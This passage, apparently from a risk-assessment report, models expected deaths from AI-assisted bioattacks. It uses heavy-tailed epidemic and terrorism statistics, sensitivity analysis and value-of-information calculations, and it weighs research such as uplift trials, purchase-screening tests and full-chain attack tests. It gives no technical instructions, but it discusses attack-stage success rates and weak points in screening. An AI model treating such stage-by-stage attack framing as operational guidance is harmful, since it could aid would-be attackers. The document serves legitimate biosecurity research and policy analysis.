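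They also had to choose a cap, and used the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza pandemic, 100 million deaths over three years, or 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year. In today's population that would be about 140 million deaths a year. The next table shows how their estimate of yearly losses from deaths changes with the cap. The last column converts those losses into deaths, using their value of $1.3 million per life and removing their allowance for future income growth.

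| Cap (deaths per thousand people per year) | Yearly losses from deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8.9 | $339 billion | 156,000 |
| 17.8 | $519 billion | 240,000 |
| 35.6 | $640 billion | 295,000 |
| None short of human extinction | $1,283 billion | 592,000 |

On the fitted curve, a pandemic beyond the 17.8 cap happens about once every 1,800 years. Without the cap, such pandemics account for more than half of all expected deaths.

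Very large outbreaks matter much less for expected economic losses than for expected deaths. Removing the cap raises expected output losses only from $112 billion to $118 billion a year. Across the five outbreaks that Glennerster and colleagues compared, a tenfold increase in intensity went with only about a threefold increase in lost output.

### Longer records and a rival curve

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, went back further, to 429 BC, and collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people. Three of them, the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza, account for 74% of the deaths. For the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, they estimated a tail parameter of 1.62. The exponent used here is the reciprocal of that parameter, 0.62.

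That exponent implies an infinite mean, so Cirillo and Taleb adjusted the calculation to account for the size of the world's population. Their adjusted mean for all 72 epidemics is 7 million deaths, compared with a simple average of 4.9 million. They argue that the simple average is too low because the worst outbreak the distribution allows has probably not happened yet.

With only 25 epidemics in the tail, the exponent is very uncertain. The standard error they report implies a 90% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.3, so the true mean could be finite even without a cap, as they acknowledge. Death tolls for ancient epidemics are also rough estimates. If their figures for the Plague of Justinian are right, it killed about 150 people per thousand per year, more than eight times the cap that Glennerster and colleagues chose, which is a cautious assumption rather than a natural limit.

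Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fits them at least as well as a power law. The power law fits equally well only for the 21 epidemics that killed more than about 350,000 people. Its exponent also keeps rising as smaller epidemics are excluded, as it would if the data were log-normal. A log-normal distribution always has a finite mean, so Corral considers an infinite mean unproven.

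This criticism of the statistics is fair, but accepting it does not lower the estimate of expected deaths. Corral's fitted curve has a mean of about 25 million deaths, and more than half of that comes from outbreaks that would kill more people than there are in the world. Capping outbreaks at 7.7 billion deaths lowers the mean to about 14 million, which is twice Cirillo and Taleb's figure. An analyst who prefers the log-normal still needs a cap, and most of the expected deaths still come from outbreaks larger than any on record.

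### Deaths from terrorism

Deaths from terrorist attacks have a lighter-tailed distribution than deaths from epidemics. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) covers 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and reports an exponent of 2.4 for those that killed at least ten people. That exponent describes the density of the distribution and is one larger than the exponent used here, so the comparable figure is 1.4, which is high enough for the mean to be finite.

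They then removed the attack on New York of 11 September 2001 from the data and used the remaining attacks to estimate the probability of an event of that size. A power law gives a 30% to 35% chance of at least one in the 40 years, a stretched exponential 19%, and a log-normal 11%. The data could not rule out any of the three curves. The largest remaining attack killed about 500 people, so each curve has to be extrapolated to more than five times that toll, and even over that distance the estimates differ by a factor of about three.

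The exponent also differs between kinds of attack. When attackers and targets came from different countries, the comparable exponent was 0.93, low enough for an infinite mean. Clauset and Woodard report that attacks with unconventional weapons have a heavier tail than those with guns or explosives, but that chemical and biological attacks are so rare at every size that they add little to the overall chance of a very large event.

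*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objected to predicting rare events from history alone. In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard replied that the sizes of attacks worldwide follow a remarkably smooth pattern, which suggests that the frequency of small attacks contains information about large ones. This defence is reasonable for bombs and guns, but there are hardly any small attacks with contagious weapons to extrapolate from, and a pattern found in attacks with explosives need not hold for a weapon that keeps spreading after the attack.

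### How Righetti's figure compares

Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic came from averages that mostly lie between 1 million and 4.5 million. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers those averages to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. Under Righetti's other central values, expected deaths from lone attackers would be about 1,500 to 6,800 a year with the largest epidemics included and about 600 to 1,700 without them.

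The figure of 2.5 million therefore makes sense only if it includes very large epidemics. But Righetti's 90% interval of 100,000 to 10 million gives them almost no weight. A log-normal distribution with that interval puts only one epidemic in 2,000 above 100 million deaths. The curve that Glennerster and colleagues use, with Righetti's assumption of two years per epidemic, puts about one in 110 above that level. Righetti has in effect combined a mean from a heavy-tailed record with a range that implies a much lighter tail.

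The lighter tail has some support. Righetti notes that forecasters, especially subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics killing more than 100 million people were far less likely than the historical record implies. They may have believed that such a virus is very hard to design. If they are right, the interval is sensible and the mean should be lower. If the historical tail is right, the mean is about right but the top of the interval is too low. The low end also has a problem, because Righetti associates 100,000 deaths with Ebola, but the West African epidemic of 2013–16 killed about 11,000 people.

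### Whether natural epidemics are a fair guide

The best argument for using natural epidemics is that Righetti's model uses them only to estimate how large an outbreak becomes once it has killed 10,000 people. The historical record contains many outbreaks that passed that point, and other factors in the model cover how often people attack and whether an outbreak takes hold. A deliberately released virus would also spread through the same populations as a natural one, and the same hospitals would treat the patients.

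Medicine has improved since the epidemics behind Marani and colleagues' power law, which occurred in a world almost without antibiotics or modern vaccines. Glennerster and colleagues allow for this progress by using the number of epidemics in the past 20 years, but they assume that the mix of small and large ones has stayed the same. If modern medicine mostly prevents outbreaks from becoming enormous, this assumption makes the tail of the distribution too heavy. If it mostly stops small outbreaks early, the ones that escape control will be larger on average, and the tail could be too light.

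The response to an outbreak can also change how rare it appears in the historical record. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries if nobody had tried to contain it. At eight times the intensity, it would have been expected once every 209 years instead of every 59.

The record of deliberate attacks points to much lower tolls. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports an average of 330 casualties in a series of Japanese wartime attacks on Chinese towns, and one attack that led to an outbreak with an estimated 30,000 deaths. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in another review it cites, only one killed anyone. Few of these attackers had a weapon that could cause a pandemic, so we can infer little from their attacks about what would happen if someone did.

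Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect engineered diseases to be worse than natural ones mainly because evolution is unlikely to produce the worst combination of traits. Natural diseases often face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing their hosts, but a designer would not have to follow the same path as evolution. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that no existing disease combines the worst levels of every trait, and that one capable of causing extinction would have to reach remote populations and overcome natural resistance and medical countermeasures. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* goes further, arguing that advanced biotechnology may be close to making possible pandemics that kill more than half of humanity, though it notes that societies have recovered from losses on that scale.

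Natural epidemics therefore seem a reasonable guide to the middle of the distribution, especially for a lone attacker copying a known virus. They are a poor guide to the largest outbreaks, whose likelihood depends on whether designers can make more dangerous pathogens than evolution has. Montague argues that nobody can predict how a new agent will behave outside the laboratory, which is a reason to doubt that designers can do this soon.

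### Extending a power law to billions of deaths

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a power law to estimate the chance that a biological attack causes human extinction. They took an exponent of 0.5 from earlier work on chemical and biological terrorism and assumed one attack a year. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then (5 billion)^−0.5, or about 14 in a million. They assumed that one in ten such attacks would end in extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million per year. A similar calculation for wars, with an exponent of 0.41, gives 0.5 in a million.

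They call this extrapolation naive and warn that the true risk could differ by many orders of magnitude. Changing the exponent alone can make that much difference. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the probability of an attack that kills 5 billion people by a factor of nine, and raising it to 1.4, the exponent for terrorism in general, reduces it by a factor of about 500 million.

The starting point is also too high. The formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but most of the incidents behind the figure of one attack a year killed nobody. If only one incident in 42 is deadly, as in the cited review, the estimate falls from 1.4 in a million to about 0.03 in a million. The formula also implies that about one attack in 30 kills more than 1,000 people, but none of those 42 incidents did.

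Expected deaths depend just as heavily on the largest toll an attack can cause. With one attack a year and an exponent of 0.5, the formula gives about 6,300 expected deaths a year if an attack can kill at most 10 million people, and 141,000 if it can kill up to 5 billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that governments may save more lives by preventing the worst attacks than by preventing more common ones. This follows for any exponent below one, but their data cannot show that the exponent stays below one up to 5 billion deaths.

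### How AI could change the tail

Most estimates of AI's effect concern how often attacks occur, because chatbots might help more people complete one. AI could also make the worst outbreaks worse without adding any attacks, and a small increase in how fast a disease spreads could be enough to do this.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) points out that growth rates can have a thin tail while death tolls have a very heavy one. Suppose an outbreak multiplies its initial toll by e^g, where the total growth g follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. The death toll then follows a Pareto distribution whose exponent is one divided by the average of g, so an average of 1.43 gives an exponent of 0.7. If AI helped attackers raise that average by a sixth, the exponent would fall to 0.6. With the 1 billion cap used earlier, median deaths would rise only from 27,000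 to 32,000, but mean deaths would rise from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

AI could also lower expected deaths by helping defenders respond faster, but designing vaccines sooner may save less time than it seems. It took about two years from the detection of COVID-19 to make enough vaccine for 70% of the world, and Glennerster and colleagues attribute most of that delay to expanding production, not to discovering or approving the vaccines. AI would do more to make very large death tolls less likely if it also sped up manufacturing, or if governments had already built the factories.

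A change in who attacks could also affect the tail. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (jefftk, 2023), a blog post by someone who works on detecting engineered pandemics, considers people who believe the world would be better off without humans. They would see no point in an attack that killed thousands, so they would not appear in the record of smaller attacks. If AI made a far deadlier attack feasible, some of them might try. The argument rests on a guess about motives, and the post describes the belief as uncommon but "not that rare" without giving figures. If the argument is right, the frequency of small attacks cannot be used to estimate the frequency of the largest ones, contrary to what Clauset and Woodard found for terrorism as a whole.

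Current methods could easily miss a change of this kind. Uplift trials measure how many people complete a task, which helps estimate the number of successful attacks but not the deaths from each. Expert surveys usually ask for a 90% interval. Suppose AI caused one epidemic in a hundred to kill 1 billion people, while the rest still killed 2.5 million on average. The mean death toll would rise fivefold, to 12.5 million, but the 5th and 95th percentiles, which bound the interval, would hardly change. To detect the change, a modeller would have to ask experts how likely an epidemic is to kill more than 100 million people, with and without AI.

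## Which factors drive the result, and what evidence is worth gathering

When a single chain of factors is multiplied together, a 1% change in any factor, such as the number of capable people or deaths per epidemic, changes the result by 1%. The factors differ in how wrong their current estimates could be and in how far AI or a safeguard could change their true values.

This rule fails when an analyst adds up several groups of attackers, because a change in one group's factor affects the total only in proportion to that group's share of it. In Righetti's baseline, biology PhDs account for 76% of attacks, so a 1% rise in their laboratory success raises the total by 0.76%. The same rise for science graduates raises it by 0.20%. In the AI coaching scenario, graduates account for 61% of attacks and PhDs for 21%. An analyst who used the baseline to choose which group to study would therefore pick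 the wrong one for judging AI coaching.

### Moving one factor at a time

A tornado chart is the simplest way to compare uncertain factors. The analyst holds every factor at its central value, moves one from the low end of its range to the high end, and draws the resulting range of outcomes as a horizontal bar. Repeating this for each factor and stacking the bars with the longest at the top gives the chart its funnel shape. The table lists the results for selected factors in Righetti's baseline of about 3,800 deaths a year, using the earlier hand calculation and Righetti's 90% intervals as the ranges.

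| Factor | Deaths per year at the low end | Deaths per year at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Radicalization rate, PhDs | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 150 | 15,000 |
| Radicalization rate, graduates | 3,100 | 11,000 |
| Number of PhDs | 1,700 | 8,700 |
| Laboratory success, PhDs | 1,600 | 8,200 |
| Escalation | 1,900 | 7,700 |
| Laboratory success, graduates | 3,100 | 6,200 |
| Operational success, PhDs | 2,700 | 5,400 |
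| Laboratory success, others | 3,700 | 4,200 |

The ranking of the factors depends on whether their effects are measured in deaths or as ratios. The PhDs' radicalization rate has the longest bar in deaths, but deaths per epidemic changes the result by a factor of 100, compared with 25 for the radicalization rate. The last row shows that a very uncertain factor can have little effect on the result, a point also made in *Value of Information Analysis via Active Learning and Knowledge Sharing* (2020). Righetti's range for the laboratory success of people without science degrees spans a factor of 40, but so few of their attacks succeed that varying it barely changes the total.

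A tornado chart varies one factor at a time, so it cannot show what happens when two change together. Righetti tested a joint change for science graduates. Estimated deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only their laboratory success rate rises, from 1% to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their radicalization rate rises, from 0.03 to 1 per million. If both rise, estimated deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

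In the hand calculation, graduates cause about 780 of the 3,800 baseline deaths. Multiplying laboratory success by 10 adds about 7,000 deaths, and multiplying the radicalization rate by about 33 adds about 25,000. Making both changes multiplies the graduates' 780 deaths by 333. This adds about 259,000 deaths, eight times the sum of the separate effects, because there are more attempts and each is more likely to succeed.

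Both values in this test are well above the upper ends of Righetti's intervals (4% and 0.3 per million). Together they imply 20 attempts a year by graduates and a successful attack about every two years, so the result is more useful as a demonstration of the interaction than as a forecast. Righetti considers the interaction plausible but hard to measure, and warns that a model without it could greatly underestimate the risk.

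### Shares of the variance

The log-variances of independent factors add up, so dividing each factor's log-variance by the total gives its share of the uncertainty. The table shows these shares separately for PhDs and graduates in Righetti's baseline.

| Factor | Share for PhDs | Share for graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Radicalization rate | 38% | 33% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 38% | 33% |
| Laboratory success | 10% | 21% |
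| Number of people | 10% | 3% |
| Escalation | 3% | 3% |
| Operational success | 2% | 6% |

Righetti attributes the wide intervals to uncertainty about the PhDs' radicalization rate and about very severe epidemics, and these shares fit that explanation. They also show that even a perfect laboratory study would do little to narrow the overall estimate. Knowing the PhDs' laboratory success exactly would narrow the interval for the deaths they cause from 1,750-fold to about 1,200-fold, while knowing their radicalization rate exactly would narrow it to about 360-fold.

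Research can reduce the part of this uncertainty that comes from gaps in knowledge, but not the part that comes from chance, a distinction drawn in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025). Righetti based the range for deaths per epidemic largely on differences between past epidemics, so much of that range reflects chance. If all of it does, and the analyst excludes it, the radicalization rate accounts for 61% of the remaining uncertainty in the estimate for PhDs, and the number of people and laboratory success account for 15% each.

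Sobol indices extend variance shares to models that are not simple products. A factor's first-order index is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned that factor's exact value. Its total index also includes the variance from its interactions with other factors. For the logarithm of a product of independent factors, the two indices are equal and match the shares in the table.

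For deaths themselves, the first-order and total indices differ greatly. The PhDs' radicalization rate has a first-order index of about 4% and a total index of about 86%, and the first-order indices of all six factors sum to only 8%. Most of the variance in deaths comes from rare draws in which several factors are high at once, so learning the value of any one factor removes little of it. An analyst who reports a Sobol index therefore has to state whether it refers to deaths or to their logarithm.

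### What information is worth

Variance shares show which factors make an estimate uncertain, but they don't show whether better knowledge would lead anyone to act differently. The expected value of perfect information measures this:

**Value of perfect information = average result of choosing after learning the truth − average result of the best choice now**

Suppose a company is considering a safeguard that costs $3 billion a year. It does not know how much harm the safeguard would prevent, but it considers three levels of risk possible. All the figures are invented.

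| Level of risk | Probability | Harm prevented per year | Net benefit of adopting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | $1 billion | −$2 billion | Skip |
| Medium | 30% | $4 billion | $1 billion | Adopt |
| High | 20% | $20 billion | $17 billion | Adopt |

On current knowledge, the safeguard has an average net benefit of $2.7 billion a year, so the company should adopt it. If the company could learn the true risk level first, it would skip the safeguard when the risk was low and save $2 billion a year. There is a 50% chance that the risk is low, so perfect information is worth $1 billion a year. Learning that the risk is medium or high is worth nothing, since the company would have adopted the safeguard anyway.

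If the safeguard cost $0.8 billion, it would be worth adopting at every level of risk, so perfect information would be worth nothing, even though the harm prevented varies by a factor of 20. Information is worth most, about $2.9 billion, when the safeguard costs $5.7 billion, because adopting it and skipping it then look equally good on current knowledge. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* gives the example of a health policy that is worth adopting if it averts more than 500 strokes. Research is worthwhile in that case only if it could move the estimate across that threshold.

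A factor can therefore explain most of the variance and still be hardly worth studying. As shown earlier, a $1 billion safeguard is worth buying across Righetti's whole range for the harm added by AI coaching, so better knowledge of the radicalization rate is worth almost nothing for that decision, despite the rate's large share of the variance. That knowledge could be worth a great deal if the safeguard cost $50 billion.

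Anterola and colleagues give a similar example for cybercrime. They estimate that public access to a very capable model adds $67.9 billion of harm a year, ignoring any help that AI gives defenders. If defenders could prevent three-quarters of the harm from common crimes such as phishing, the estimate would fall to $30.7 billion. If they could prevent all the harm from those crimes, about $18 billion would remain, still far above the paper's $1 billion reference level. Research on how much defenders can prevent could therefore change the estimate by tens of billions of dollars without bringing it below that level.

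The most valuable information may even be about an option that nobody plans to choose. Straub and colleagues compare three protection systems, and the middle one is the best choice on current knowledge. Learning the exact strength of the cheapest system is worth €459,000, because it might turn out to be strong enough, compared with €81,000 for the chosen system. Learning the cost of a failure is worth only €2,000, although the standard deviation of that cost is a third of its mean.

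The value of perfect information is only an upper limit on what a study is worth, and an imperfect study can be worth far less. In the safeguard example, a study that reports either "low risk" or "not low" and is right 80% of the time, whatever the true level, is worth only about $60 million a year, or 6% of the value of perfect information. When it reports low risk, there is still an 8% chance that the risk is high, and skipping the safeguard would then cost $17 billion. A study that is right 90% of the time is worth $530 million. When the worst case is much worse than the others, a false "low risk" result is so expensive that a company should pay a lot for accuracy.

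Two findings can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a company is considering a $3 billion safeguard that prevents $5 billion of harm, but only if AI both makes graduates much more capable and leads more of them to attempt an attack. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true. Confirming only one raises the average harm prevented to $2.5 billion, which is still less than the safeguard costs, so the finding doesn't change the company's decision and is worth nothing. Learning about both is worth $0.5 billion on average, because a quarter of the time both are true and the company adopts the safeguard for a net benefit of $2 billion. A laboratory trial of capability might therefore have no value alone but be valuable when combined with a study of motivation.

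### A published calculation for global catastrophes

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) estimated the value of research on global catastrophic risks (GCRs), using asteroids, comets and nuclear war as the example. The main options were tracking and deflecting asteroids, for $7.5 billion, and storing a year's food for everyone, for $1.8 trillion. Barrett compared them by how much each dollar reduced the chance of catastrophe, which avoids putting a price on lives. Perfect information was worth $2 billion when nuclear war was included and $400 million when it was not.

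Including nuclear war makes the choice between stockpiling food and tracking asteroids less certain, because stored food would help after a war as well as after an impact. Stockpiling then has an 80% probability of being more cost-effective. Without nuclear war, asteroid tracking has a 99.9% probability of being more cost-effective.

Barrett describes the model as notional, and its formula can give research a positive value even when the research doesn't change the choice, so its dollar amounts are a poor guide to the value of research on bioattacks. The effect of widening the scope is more relevant. Vaccine factories, for example, would help against natural epidemics as well as attacks. If natural epidemics alone justify building them, no finding about attackers can change that decision.

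### Larger uplift trials

A larger trial would mainly improve estimates of laboratory success. Hong and colleagues had about 77 people in each group, and their estimate of the ratio of success with AI to success without it spanned an 11-fold range. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. If the trial found those two rates, the interval for the ratio would run from about 1.2 to 3.3.

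A trial with biology PhDs could be much smaller. About 80 people per group would be enough to detect the rise in laboratory success that Righetti assumes, from 20% to 40%. Anterola and colleagues also want more tests of experts, because most existing tests measure how much AI helps novices. But recruiting 160 PhDs for months of work would be expensive, and graduates would still account for most of the risk AI adds in the coaching scenario.

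Uncertainty about laboratory success accounts for a small share of the variance in total deaths, but a laboratory trial is more useful to an AI company than that share suggests. The unknowns that AI does not change cancel out of the ratio between risk with and without AI, and much of the remaining uncertainty is about how much AI helps people in the laboratory.

Evidence is also worth less if a decision has to wait for it. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* weighs how much a chemical toxicity test would reduce uncertainty against its cost and duration. In the safeguard example, suppose the decision covers three years and a perfect trial takes one. Adopting the safeguard and keeping it gives an average net benefit of $8.1 billion, while going without it until the trial ends gives $7.4 billion. Adopting it immediately and dropping it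 if the trial shows the risk is low gives $10.1 billion, before subtracting the cost of the trial.

That option is available only if the company can reverse its decision. It can relax restrictions on a chatbot later, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger before the company releases a model for download.

Trials with harmless materials reveal little about how to carry out an attack, but a detailed list of the tasks on which AI helped most could show attackers where to use it. Modellers need some of that detail to estimate the probability of each stage, so researchers might publish the overall success rates and share the rest privately with modellers.

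### Tests of purchase screening

In a screening test, authorised testers check whether sellers stop suspicious orders. The results would help estimate operational success, but even a perfect test would leave some uncertainty because success also depends on other obstacles. Such a test could still help a lot, because experts disagree widely. The median expert in Righetti's survey thought about 10% of graduates could obtain the necessary material without mandatory screening, but a large cluster gave much higher figures, and some of them cited unpublished tests.

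Operational success accounts for only 2% of the variance for PhDs and 6% for graduates, so these tests may hardly narrow the estimate of yearly deaths. They could still be worth running, because they can help governments decide whether to change screening rules and show sellers what to fix.

The same details would help an attacker, so this research is riskier to publish than a laboratory trial. Testers could give the details to sellers and regulators first, and later publish only the share of orders that sellers stopped.

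### Intelligence on intent

The radicalization rate accounts for the largest share of the uncertainty that research could reduce, but Righetti expects it to be harder to narrow than most other factors, though perhaps not for government agencies with secret information. If an agency were sure that no biology PhD anywhere had made a serious attempt in thirty years, the statistical rule used earlier for laboratory accidents would put the highest plausible rate at about 0.1 attempts a year, or 0.7 per million PhDs. The top of Righetti's interval is 3 per million. If the agency instead knew of three attempts in that period, the 90% interval for the rate would span a factor of about ten rather than 100. That would narrow the interval for deaths caused by PhDs from 1,750-fold to about 540-fold.

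No agency sees every attempt, so the real gain would be smaller. Past attempts cannot be used to estimate how many people would try once AI had made success more likely. Righetti's test of the graduates' factors suggests this could matter a great deal. Interviews with people who abandoned such plans might help, if investigators can find enough of them.

Publishing individual cases could expose informants or inspire imitators, but modellers need only the number of attempts, the rough skill level of the people involved and an estimate of how many cases the agency missed.

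### Tests of the whole chain

Full-chain tests would help estimate the probabilities of several stages at once and show how those probabilities depend on one another. Following the same people through more stages could prevent errors like the fivefold underestimate that comes from multiplying the separate success rates in Hong and colleagues' trial. The tests would provide no evidence about motives or deaths per epidemic.

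Such tests could also help settle the two disputes that Anterola and colleagues leave open, about dependence between stages and about routes that can substitute for one another. The answers may differ between novices and experts, so testing only one group would not be enough. Anterola and colleagues also propose a standard procedure for questioning experts stage by stage, with a panel to examine the disputed assumptions.

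A realistic test of the full attack chain could produce a usable plan, even if each part looked harmless alone. Researchers can reduce this danger by using harmless substitutes and giving each team only part of the work, but dividing the work makes it harder to see how success at one stage affects the next.

Research on escalation could do more harm than good. Righetti estimates that an attacker has only a 50% chance of picking a design that works, even if one exists. If a published study identified the right design whenever one existed, and attackers used it, the average chance of escalation would double from 16% to 32%. In the baseline, that would add about 3,000 expected deaths a year.
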